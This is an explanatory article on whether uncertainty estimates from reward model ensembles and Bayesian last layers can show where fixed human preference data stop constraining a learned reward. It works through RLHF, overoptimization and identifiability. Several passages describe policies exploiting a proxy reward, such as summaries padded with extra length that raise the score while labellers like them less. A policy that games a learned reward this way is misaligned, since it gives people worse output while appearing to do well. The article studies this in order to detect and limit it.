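# Whether uncertainty estimates can signal where fixed human data stops constraining a learned reward

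## What does it mean for human data to constrain a learned reward?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers a numerical objective, the reward, from human judgments or behaviour. Developers use it when they cannot write the objective down. For example, nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most people can tell which of two summaries they prefer. Developers usually start by training a reward model, which scores a response or a piece of behaviour. They then train a policy, the language model or agent that acts, to get high scores from the reward model. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

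The human data are typically fixed before the policy is trained, and they cover only some kinds of response. Training then changes the policy's responses, which can drift far from anything a person has judged. For those responses, the score depends on how the reward model happens to extrapolate. An uncertainty estimate, a second number that indicates how much to trust the score, seems like a natural warning of this problem. To tell whether it works, we need to know exactly what it should detect.

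### From judgments to scores

The most common data are comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt x and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The standard statistical model of this choice, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, ties the probability of each choice to the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 between two responses' scores gives even odds that a labeller will prefer either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model r to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected one). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.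 They added an output that returns a single number to a language model, then trained the model on tens of thousands of human comparisons.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore doesn't change the fit, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A raw score of 4.2 is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

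Demonstrations are the other main source. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm watches an expert act and works backwards to a reward that would explain the actions. Experts make mistakes, so the usual likelihood assumes noisy rationality. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it this form in 2007:

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(α · Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward, with later rewards discounted, if the expert takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The parameter α represents confidence in the expert's skill. The expert acts at random when α = 0 and almost always takes the best action when α is large.

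With two available actions and α = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with Q in place of r. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) builds on this resemblance with a general framework that treats both comparisons and demonstrations as approximately rational choices from a set of options. The labeller sees that set in a comparison, but for a demonstration the modeller has to assume which alternatives the expert passed over.

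### What optimization does to the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning updates them. In both cases, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the resulting policy has moved from the starting one. It is the average of log[new probability / old probability] over responses from the new policy, and is zero when the two policies are identical.

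The conventional figure for the divergence between a best-of-n policy and the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. This figure is an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives upper bounds on the true divergence, which can be much smaller than the conventional figure. For example, if a policy always gives the same response, best-of-n doesn't change it, however large n is.

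Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used one to stop a language model from moving too far from its starting point. In the version of Stiennon and colleagues the policy maximizes

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the policy in training, π₀ the starting policy and β the strength of the penalty. They gave two reasons for the term. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps them similar to what the reward model saw in training.

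Labellers also compared human-written summaries with summaries from policies trained at different strengths of optimization, where a weaker penalty allowed stronger optimization. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization led to overoptimization, in which labellers liked the summaries less while the reward model predicted they would like them more. At the strongest optimization, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

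Human labels are too expensive for measuring the effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Most later experiments on uncertainty penalties for language models reuse this design.

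The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β (unrelated to the symbols above) depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and beyond that more data helped every proxy.

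In this experiment, the KL penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve without raising the curve, so in effect it was early stopping. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. The limitation makes sense because the penalty grows with distance from the starting policy, whether or not the human data cover the place the policy is moving to.

The models in that experiment are small and old, but later studies found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion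 parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score optimization could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons (a plain logarithm fits nearly as well). A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises that square root by only about 40%.

Gao and colleagues argue that the gold score falls, instead of levelling off, mainly because the proxy fails on responses unlike its training data. They reason that if the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, selecting on it would partly select for noise, but the gold score would still rise slowly. They use length as an example of how the proxy can fail. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn that longer is better, and the policy would then write answers far longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds.

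### The unconstrained region

That illustration can be made exact. Of all the reward functions a model could represent, the data leaves those whose loss on it is within a small tolerance of the best. The tolerance is needed because labels are noisy, and a finite dataset cannot separate two rewards that fit almost equally well. In the noiseless case, statisticians call the remaining set the version space, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) uses its size to measure what the learner does not know.

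The data constrain a new comparison between responses A and B to some prompt if all surviving rewards agree on it. For best-of-n, agreement need only mean that they score the same response higher. For reinforcement learning, which trades reward against a penalty, it should mean that they give nearly the same gap between the two scores. The unconstrained region is the set of inputs on which surviving rewards disagree. Raw scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so one has to judge an input against a reference response to the same prompt, such as a typical output of the starting policy.

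A small example shows how wide the region can be. Suppose every summary in the dataset has exactly 50 words, and consider two rewards:

- reward 1 = accuracy
- reward 2 = accuracy + 0.05 for each word above 50

On the dataset, the two rewards assign the same score to every summary and the same probability to every label, so they would tie on any held-out test set collected in the same way. But if the policy writes a 200-word summary, reward 2 scores it 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 higher than reward 1 does. If labellers compared that summary with a 50-word one of equal accuracy, reward 1 predicts that they would split evenly, and reward 2 predicts that more than 99.9% of them would choose the longer one. A policy trained on reward 2 will pad its summaries, and no label in the dataset is evidence against this.

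The same gap appears in linear algebra if the reward is a weighted sum of features, here accuracy and excess length. A comparison carries information about the weights only through the difference between the two responses' features. In this dataset the difference in excess length is always zero, so the comparisons don't constrain its weight. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) states that, for linear rewards, the feature differences must span the whole feature space to determine all the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the more general point that comparisons identify only the parameter directions that affect reward differences.

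Neural networks have no equally clean test, but *ResponseRank* (2025) offers a rule of thumb that a learned reward supports meaningful comparisons only between items or features linked by similar comparisons in the training data. If labellers only compared poems with poems and recipes with recipes, we can't conclude that a high-scoring poem ranks above a low-scoring recipe.

The region where the data constrain the reward depends on the model class as well as on the data. If the class contained only rewards that ignore length, the 50-word dataset would fully determine the 200-word case, perhaps wrongly. If the class allowed any bonus or penalty per word, the dataset could not settle any comparison across lengths above 50 words.

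Real datasets are less extreme than this one, but some are narrow in a similar way. To limit the influence of length, Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Their reward model still favored longer summaries. When an edit both improved and shortened a summary, the larger model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

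### Three ways for a learned reward to be wrong

A reward model may overrate a 200-word summary for quite different reasons. An uncertainty estimate can be expected to help with only some of them, so three cases need separate names.

In **case (a), visible disagreement**, rewards that fit the data differ on the new input, and the estimate shows it. For example, if a developer trains five reward models on the 50-word dataset and only some of them reward length, their scores for the long summary will vary widely. Eisenstein and colleagues saw something like this in 2023 with models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly equal accuracy on held-out data, yet two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

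**Case (b), hidden disagreement.** Rewards that fit the data still differ, but all five models that the developer trained learned the same one. Each adds 0.05 per word, perhaps because they all started from the same pretrained language model and kept its biases. None learned Reward 1, which fits the data equally well. The models' scores therefore agree and the uncertainty estimate stays low, even though the data still don't constrain the reward in this region.

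**Case (c), the wrong value.** Here the data constrain the reward to an incorrect value. Suppose the dataset includes thousands of comparisons between short and long summaries, and hurried labellers picked the long ones because they looked thorough. Reward 1 then no longer fits, every reward that does fit favours length, and more labels from the same people only reinforce this. The model class can cause the same problem even when the labels are correct. If true quality rises up to 80 words and then falls, but the class allows only straight lines, abundant data will determine a slope that is wrong for most lengths.

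An ideal detector of the unconstrained region fires in cases (a) and (b), where some other reward fits the data but disagrees with the learned one. It should not fire in case (c), where the data do determine the reward, even though the policy may end up behaving badly. More comparisons of the right kind fix (a) and (b), while (c) requires better labels or a richer class of models. High reward error with low uncertainty therefore does not by itself show that an estimator has failed, since one must also know whether the case was (b) or (c).

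Gold-model experiments only partly help with this. The gold model defines the true reward, so its labels cannot be biased, and Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and actual human intent as the main thing their setting leaves out. The other half of case (c) can remain, because a proxy with 3 million parameters may be unable to represent a gold model with 6 billion. Some of the fall in the gold score would then have a cause other than missing data.

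### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model can be uncertain simply because it has learned that labellers disagree. Statisticians call this randomness in the judgments aleatoric uncertainty, and more data will measure it better but will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more judgments of the right kind reduce it. Only epistemic uncertainty is relevant to where human data stops constraining the learned reward.

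A formula from information theory separates them. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use it to audit rewards inferred from language models:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each reward's prediction + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty about the label. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the epistemic part, which measures how much a label would reveal about which reward is right.

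The summaries show why it matters to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If reward 1 and reward 2 each have a probability of one half, total uncertainty for two equally accurate 50-word summaries is 1 bit, the maximum. All of it is aleatoric, because both rewards predict an even split. For a 200-word summary against an equally accurate 50-word one, the rewards predict 50% and 99.9%. Total uncertainty is then about 0.81 bits, of which 0.50 is aleatoric and 0.31 epistemic. Total uncertainty is therefore lower on the comparison that the data leave open, so a warning based on it would flag the wrong comparison.

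Some published methods measure the wrong quantity for detecting where human data stops constraining the reward. In its survey of uncertainty-aware reward models, *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that models trained to output a mean and a variance for each response capture aleatoric noise, and that others treat a small gap between two scores as a sign of uncertainty without modelling uncertainty about the reward.

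### The posterior as the ideal

Listing the surviving rewards treats them all alike. Bayesian inference gives them weights. One starts from a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that expresses what seems plausible before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the likelihood:

P(reward | data) ∝ P(data | reward) × P(reward)

Updating a prior over rewards with human data gives a posterior, an approach Ramachandran and Amir introduced for demonstrations. In their motivating example, an expert in a four-state problem keeps returning to one state. A high reward in that state explains the behaviour, but so does a high reward in either of two other states that the expert often reaches from it. The posterior keeps all three explanations, whereas a method that returns a single reward has to choose one.

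When the human data are comparisons instead of demonstrations, the Bradley-Terry model supplies the likelihood. The posterior then gives a distribution over the difference in reward between two responses. Practical estimators are meant to approximate the spread of that distribution, either by training several reward models (an ensemble) or by keeping a distribution over the weights of a network's last layer.

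Even the exact posterior equals the prior in directions the data don't inform. If the weight on each extra word has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, independent of the other weights, then after training on the 50-word dataset it contributes a standard deviation of 7.5 to the score of a 200-word summary. It will still contribute 7.5 after a million more 50-word comparisons, because that number comes from the choice of prior. A prior concentrated tightly around 0.05 per word would fit the data just as well but give almost no uncertainty, which reproduces case (b) even though the Bayesian inference is exact.

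A posterior also does not make a policy cautious unless the designer separately chooses to penalize the spread in reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward. With equal weight on reward 1 and reward 2, the average reward still rises by 0.025 per extra word, so a 200-word summary gets a bonus of 3.75.

Exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for large models. The 2007 algorithm sampled rewards one after another and was tested on at most 1,000 states. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) fit an approximate posterior with a neural network and report the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels, on two Atari games. Their posterior is trained only where data are provided, so they recommend also training it on states that the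 expert never visited. Without those states, the network's uncertainty about unfamiliar states is itself an extrapolation.

### What more data of the same kind cannot settle

Even with infinite data, some ambiguity about the reward would remain. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much for several kinds of data. They call a reward partially identifiable when even unlimited data can only narrow it to a set of rewards. They consider this ambiguity harmless for a given use if every reward in the set leads to the same result.

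Several ambiguities in a learned reward don't affect which behavior is best. One is a constant added to the reward of every response to a given prompt. In tasks with many steps, another is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy doesn't change.

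Whether comparisons reveal the scale of the reward depends on the noise in labellers' choices. If labellers always choose the better option, their choices reveal only an order, and doubling every reward would leave those choices unchanged. Bradley-Terry noise reveals the scale because labellers choose the worse option more often when the two rewards are closer. The deterministic labels in the gold-model experiment lacked this information, so Gao and colleagues had to rescale their proxies afterwards against labels that recorded the gold model's confidence. Changing the scale does not change the winner of best-of-n, but it does affect any method that weighs reward against a penalty, and it can matter where outcomes are random.

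Other ambiguities are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Demonstrations and comparisons don't constrain the reward in situations that cannot arise in the training environment. The data may also determine only an action's average reward over its possible outcomes, not the reward for each outcome. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of those outcomes later change, the learned reward can be "essentially unconstrained in the deployment environment". The result assumes that the reward depends on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

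The same is true of how much the learned reward changes with each added word. This value makes no difference to a policy that writes 50-word summaries, but it matters a great deal for one that has learned to write 200-word summaries. Another million comparisons between 50-word summaries would not constrain it, whereas a modest number of comparisons between 200-word and 50-word summaries would immediately begin to constrain it.

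## How does an ensemble of reward models express uncertainty?

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same human judgments, and each model learns one of the many rewards that fit them. If the models give similar scores to familiar responses but very different scores to a new one, the judgments probably don't determine the new response's score. *RewardUQ* describes ensembles as the predominant way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty.

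### Building and reading an ensemble

A typical recipe, close to that of Gleave and Irving (2022) in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, has four steps:

1. Copy a pretrained language model K times, and give each copy a new final layer, or head, which has random weights and outputs one number.
2. Train each copy on the same human comparisons.
3. Score a new response with all K models.
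4. Use the average as the reward and the spread as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. If r_k is the score from member k, then

r̄ = (1/K) Σ r_k

u = √[ Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) ]

Five members trained on the dataset in which every summary has 50 words might learn bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.07 for each extra word. They would give identical scores to an accurate 50-word summary. For an equally accurate 200-word summary, the bonuses would come to 0, 1.5, 3, 7.5 and 10.5, so the average bonus would be 4.5 and u would be about 4.4.

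Disagreement among the ensemble's members mostly excludes labellers' own randomness, as it should. If labellers split evenly between two responses, every well-trained member learns a reward gap of about 0, so the members agree.

### Members as samples from the posterior

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) treats the untrained ensemble members as samples from a prior over reward functions. Training moves each member towards the data, but a member can keep its initial value in directions that the data do not constrain. For example, comparisons between 50-word summaries do not affect the weight for excess length, so that weight varies as much across members as it did before training, just as the exact posterior keeps the spread of its prior.

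Ordinary training can easily destroy this agreement with the posterior. Many developers use weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. It would shrink every member's length weight to zero, and the members would then agree for a reason that has nothing to do with the judgments. The remedy is to pull each member towards its own random starting point instead, by adding this term to its loss:

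(λ/d) · ‖θ_k − θ_k,start‖²

Here θ_k stands for the d trainable parameters of member k, and λ sets the strength of the pull. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) calls the method anchored ensembling.

If the data pull a single weight towards a value m with strength D, and the anchor pulls it towards its start w₀ with strength λ, training settles at (Dm + λw₀)/(D + λ). The members therefore keep a fraction λ/(D + λ) of their initial spread. With no relevant data they keep all of it, which is correct. If D is 99 times λ, they keep 1%, whereas the exact posterior would keep 10% (the square root of that fraction, if λ matches the prior). The ensemble is overconfident where data are plentiful, though this matters less for finding the unconstrained region. Drawing the starting points from a wider distribution can correct the error. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* proves that a procedure of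 this type recovers the exact posterior whenever the likelihood and the prior are jointly normal.

Neural networks trained on comparisons do not meet that condition. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) points out that ordinary ensembles are not guaranteed to sample from the right distribution, even when they perform well. Training may also lead many different starting points to the same solution.

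Even with perfect sampling, a small ensemble can misjudge uncertainty. With five draws from a normal distribution, the measured standard deviation falls between 0.35 and 1.7 times the true one 95% of the time. Rare alternatives are also easy to miss. If nine in ten plausible rewards share the same bonus for length and the tenth has none, five independent draws will all have the bonus 59% of the time, hiding the disagreement by chance alone (case (b)).

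### What makes the members differ

In practice the members are far from independent draws, because they share most of their history. Developers can vary several things, listed here roughly from the weakest source of difference to the strongest:

| Source of difference | What can vary | Cost of K members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads on a frozen network | The last layer or layers | Little more than one model |
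| Dropout masks | Which features a random mask deletes | One model to train, plus K passes through the layers after the mask |
| Low-rank adapters | A small correction to the weights inside the network | Few trainable parameters, but K passes to score a response |
| Random seeds in fine-tuning | All weights, from a shared pretrained start | K full fine-tunings, and K models to store and run |
| Resampled data | Also the comparisons each member sees | The same, with less data per member |
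| Separate pretraining | Also the features learned before any human judgment | K pretrainings on top of the rest |

Separate heads add little compute because the most compute-intensive part of the network runs only once per response. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained parallel heads on a frozen two-billion-parameter model, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. But if a head is linear and the comparisons determine all its weights, its loss has a single minimum, so heads that aren't anchored to their initial weights converge on the same scores with enough training. Heads with hidden layers can settle in different minima. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) uses such heads and anchors each one to its own initial weights. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) attaches an ensemble of up to 100 members to a reward model of about nine billion parameters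 with only a small increase in size. Its members combine trainable networks with random "prior" networks, which is another way to preserve initial differences.

All these heads use the same features, which limits how their predictions can differ. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into one part from varying the small added components and another from varying the main network. An ensemble on one fixed network can express only the first part.

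Dropout randomly deletes some of a network's features, and a developer can score the same response under K different masks. The spread of the scores depends on the size of the learned weights, whether or not the data determined them. Suppose a mask before a linear final layer deletes each feature with probability 10% and scales up the rest to compensate. If the model learned a length bonus that adds 7.5 to the score of a 200-word summary, that bonus has a standard deviation of 2.5 across masks. If it learned a bonus of 0, the standard deviation is 0, although the data does not determine the bonus in either case.

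Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA. The matrix A has r rows and B has r columns, with r much smaller than the width d of W. Because B starts at zero, the bodies of all the ensemble members start out identical. LoRA greatly reduces the number of parameters to train. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used it to build a five-member ensemble from a seven-billion-parameter model, training only 1.25% as many parameters as the model contains.

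Fine-tuning whole copies of the model allows more variation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used five members that differed only in their random seeds, which set the head's initial weights and the order of the data. They considered this to take relatively little compute, since a larger reward model would need new pretraining.

The shared start still has a price, which Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They studied models that predict text, not reward models. Some members shared the first part of their training and then continued separately on the remaining data in different orders. Compared with fully independent training runs, the spread fell by approximately

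share of spread lost = 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Sharing half the training loses about 63% of the spread, and sharing 90% would lose about 82%. Continuing the training with low-rank adapters instead of updating all the weights cut the spread by a further factor of two to four. Members of a reward model ensemble usually share all of pretraining and separate only for a short fine-tuning, so by this formula they would lose most of their spread. The experiment did not test whether the formula still holds when fine-tuning changes the task.

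Resampling adds variation by giving ensemble members different data. Gleave and Irving randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each member, so a typical member trained on half the dataset. Coste and colleagues chose not to resample because training on less data made individual models worse. Resampling shows how much the reward depends on the particular labels collected, but it does little where the data doesn't constrain the reward. For example, if every summary in the dataset is 50 words long, no member trains on a 200-word summary.

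Only separate pretraining lets ensemble members learn different features from the beginning. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and found that these models disagreed more than models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Pretraining a large model five times is rarely affordable. A cheaper option is to fine-tune existing models from different families, since an ensemble that combines only scores does not need matching architectures.

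Gleave and Irving suspected an unavoidable trade-off. Staying close to a pretrained model lets a reward model learn from few comparisons, but it also keeps the ensemble's members similar.

### Forcing adapters apart

Zhai and colleagues found that members with separate low-rank adapters were too alike to give useful uncertainty estimates, so they added a term that rewards diversity. They stack the A matrices of all N members into one matrix with Nr rows. If the members are identical, the stacked matrix has rank r, and if all its rows are independent, it has rank Nr. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so training maximizes a smoother substitute:

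‖A‖_* / ‖A‖_F

The numerator, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The denominator, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing by it stops training from raising the ratio by making the weights larger. With k equal singular values, the ratio is √k. For five members, it can therefore rise from √r when they are identical to √(5r) when they are fully independent, a factor of about 2.2. Random rows in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the ratio should start near its maximum, and the term mainly keeps members from becoming more alike during training.

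In a summarization experiment with a 350-million-parameter reward model, the plain ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly early in policy training. After that, it barely distinguished good responses from those of overoptimized policies. With the diversity term, the uncertainty rose more gradually throughout training, but computing the singular values takes extra time.

There are two reasons to be cautious about treating this spread as a sample of plausible rewards. The term separates the members' weights, but different weights can produce the same scores. Zhai and colleagues also apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the members' average score, so an individual member need not fit the judgments. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a related problem with a different diversity penalty on text prediction. It increased the spread at every model size, but mostly by making the individual members worse, and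 disagreement that arises this way is not evidence that the data leave a question open.

### Different scores without disagreement

Another source of misleading spread comes from the comparisons themselves. Comparisons leave a constant free for each prompt, and each member can settle on a different one. Suppose five members score responses A and B to the same prompt. Centring subtracts each member's average score for the pair:

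| Member | A, raw | B, raw | A, centred | B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −1.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −2.0 | −3.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Every member scores A exactly 1 point above B and predicts that 73% of labellers would prefer A. Their raw scores for A have a standard deviation of about 2.5, but this spread doesn't reflect disagreement about the preference, and centring the scores reduces it to 0.

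Members can also agree on a response's raw score when they disagree about which response is better. If all five members gave A a raw score of 2 but gave B scores from 0 to 4, A would appear certain. Eisenstein and colleagues note that free constants also make the ensemble's minimum and median meaningless. In the table, the lowest score for both responses comes from member 5, so a cautious rule that used the minimum would use only that member's scores.

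Their solution, which *RewardUQ* also uses, is to add a small penalty on the sum of the two scores in each training pair:

γ · (r_k(x, preferred) + r_k(x, rejected))²

For member 1 the sum is 4.2 + 3.2 = 7.4. Lowering both scores by 3.7 brings the sum to zero without changing the gap, so the penalty removes the constant and leaves the fit unchanged. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked. The loss that Zhai and colleagues give has no such term, so part of their measured spread could come from these constants.

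The penalty acts only on training pairs, so a member's constant for a new prompt still depends on how it extrapolates. It is more direct to measure the spread across members of the gap r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B), where B is a reference response. The constant cancels exactly, but the spread also includes disagreement about B. Gleave and Irving instead took the variance of the members' predicted preference probabilities, which depend only on the gap. But probabilities change little near 0 and 1. Gaps of 5 and 8 become 99.3% and 99.97%, so a large disagreement about the reward becomes a very small difference in probability.

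None of this arises when people rate responses individually, for example for factual accuracy, because those labels fix the level of the score.

### Merging the members into one model

The memory and computation needed to run K reward models throughout policy training grow in proportion to K. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights instead of their scores. It fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained model, varying the data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and sometimes starting from different checkpoints. It then averages each weight across these models and uses the single resulting model as the reward.

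Averaging the weights of nonlinear networks could easily produce a useless model. It works here because fine-tuned models that share a pretrained starting point stay close enough that mixing their weights gives a model at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies, taken in the same proportions. Models trained separately from scratch lack this property, so the method can't use separate pretraining, which is the strongest source of diversity.

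In a summarization experiment, a policy trained on the average of six small reward models beat one trained on the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by a larger language model. Averaging more models delayed overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

The merged model gives only one score per response, so it provides no disagreement signal. Ramé and colleagues list this as a limitation compared with ordinary ensembles. A developer could keep the original M models and run them on selected responses, but that would bring back the extra compute that merging avoids.

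Their simplified theory also predicts that if a fraction p of training runs learn a feature, averaging the models' scores makes that feature's contribution proportional to p, while averaging the model weights makes it proportional to p². A length bonus learned by one run in five shrinks to 4% of its full strength under weight averaging, compared with 20% under score averaging. A bonus learned by every run keeps its full strength under both. Weight averaging therefore suppresses quirks that would have appeared as disagreement in an ensemble, but it does not reduce errors that all the members share.

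*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) makes eight copies of certain layers inside one reward model, lets the copies specialize during training, and merges them afterwards. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the better versions of this method generally reached higher gold scores than four-member ensembles or a three-model weight average. The merged model again produces a single score, so there is no spread of scores to show where human judgments stop constraining the reward.

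## How does a Bayesian last layer express uncertainty?

Most reward models consist of a large network followed by a single linear layer, which turns the network's output into a score. An ensemble needs several such models, or at least several heads, to estimate uncertainty, but a Bayesian last layer needs only one model. It keeps the large network fixed, treats the last layer's weights as unknown, and measures how tightly the human comparisons constrain them.

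### From comparisons to a distribution over weights

Let z be the features of a response, meaning the list of numbers that the network passes to its last layer for that prompt and response. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = θ · z

Under the prior, each weight in θ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. λ is the prior precision, and a larger λ means a stronger belief that the weights are small.

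In comparison i, the labeller prefers a response with features z_i⁺ to one with features z_i⁻. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between the two scores, which is θ · d_i, where d_i = z_i⁺ − z_i⁻. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is therefore

L(θ) = Σ −log σ(θ · d_i) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

The first term is the ordinary training loss and the second is weight decay. The exact posterior has no simple formula, so researchers use the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a normal distribution:

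1. Train the last layer as usual to find θ̂, the weights that minimize L. The slope of L is zero there.
2. Near θ̂, approximate L by a quadratic bowl: L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂). The matrix H, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of L and describes how steeply the bowl rises in each direction.
3. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L). With a quadratic L, this is a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹.

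The second derivative of −log σ(g) is p(1 − p), where p = σ(g) is the predicted probability of the labeller's choice. This gives

H = λI + Σ p_i(1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ

Each comparison makes the bowl steeper only along the direction in which its two responses differ. The uncertainty about a response's score is the standard deviation of θ · z:

u(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Weight decay can erase this uncertainty in an ensemble, but not in a Bayesian last layer, which estimates uncertainty from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. In a direction without data, that curvature is just λ, the weight decay coefficient.

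Restricting the method to the last layer makes it computationally feasible. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) point out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* that the number of entries in H is the square of the number of weights. H would have about 5 × 10¹⁵ entries for all the weights of their 70-million-parameter model, but about 262,000 for the last layer, where they count about 512 weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) likewise describes the last layer as a good compromise between computation and accuracy.

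### An example with two features

Suppose a response has two features, and 100 comparisons each involve responses that differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. Labellers split evenly, so p = 0.5 and every comparison has weight 0.25. The prior precision is 1. H is then diagonal, with entries

- first feature: 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26
- second feature: 1 + 0 = 1

The uncertainty is 1/√26 ≈ 0.20 for a response with features (1, 0), and 1.0 for one with features (0, 1). The second weight is as uncertain as it was before any labeller made a choice. If the second feature is length above 50 words, this is the earlier dataset of 50-word summaries, and the uncertainty is correctly high for long summaries, which the data don't constrain.

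The labels in this example are as random as they can be, yet the first weight has low uncertainty. The estimate therefore leaves out aleatoric uncertainty. Ensemble disagreement mostly leaves it out too.

Lopsided choices constrain the size of a weight less than an even split does. If the gap were 3, labellers would choose the same response 95% of the time, and each comparison would have a weight of only 0.045. The uncertainty for (1, 0) would then be 0.43, because a gap of 3 and a gap of 4 lead to nearly the same choices. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out these comparison weights, so that each new comparison only adds one term to H. Without them, the uncertainty for (1, 0) is 0.10 in both cases, while for (0, 1) it stays at 1.0.

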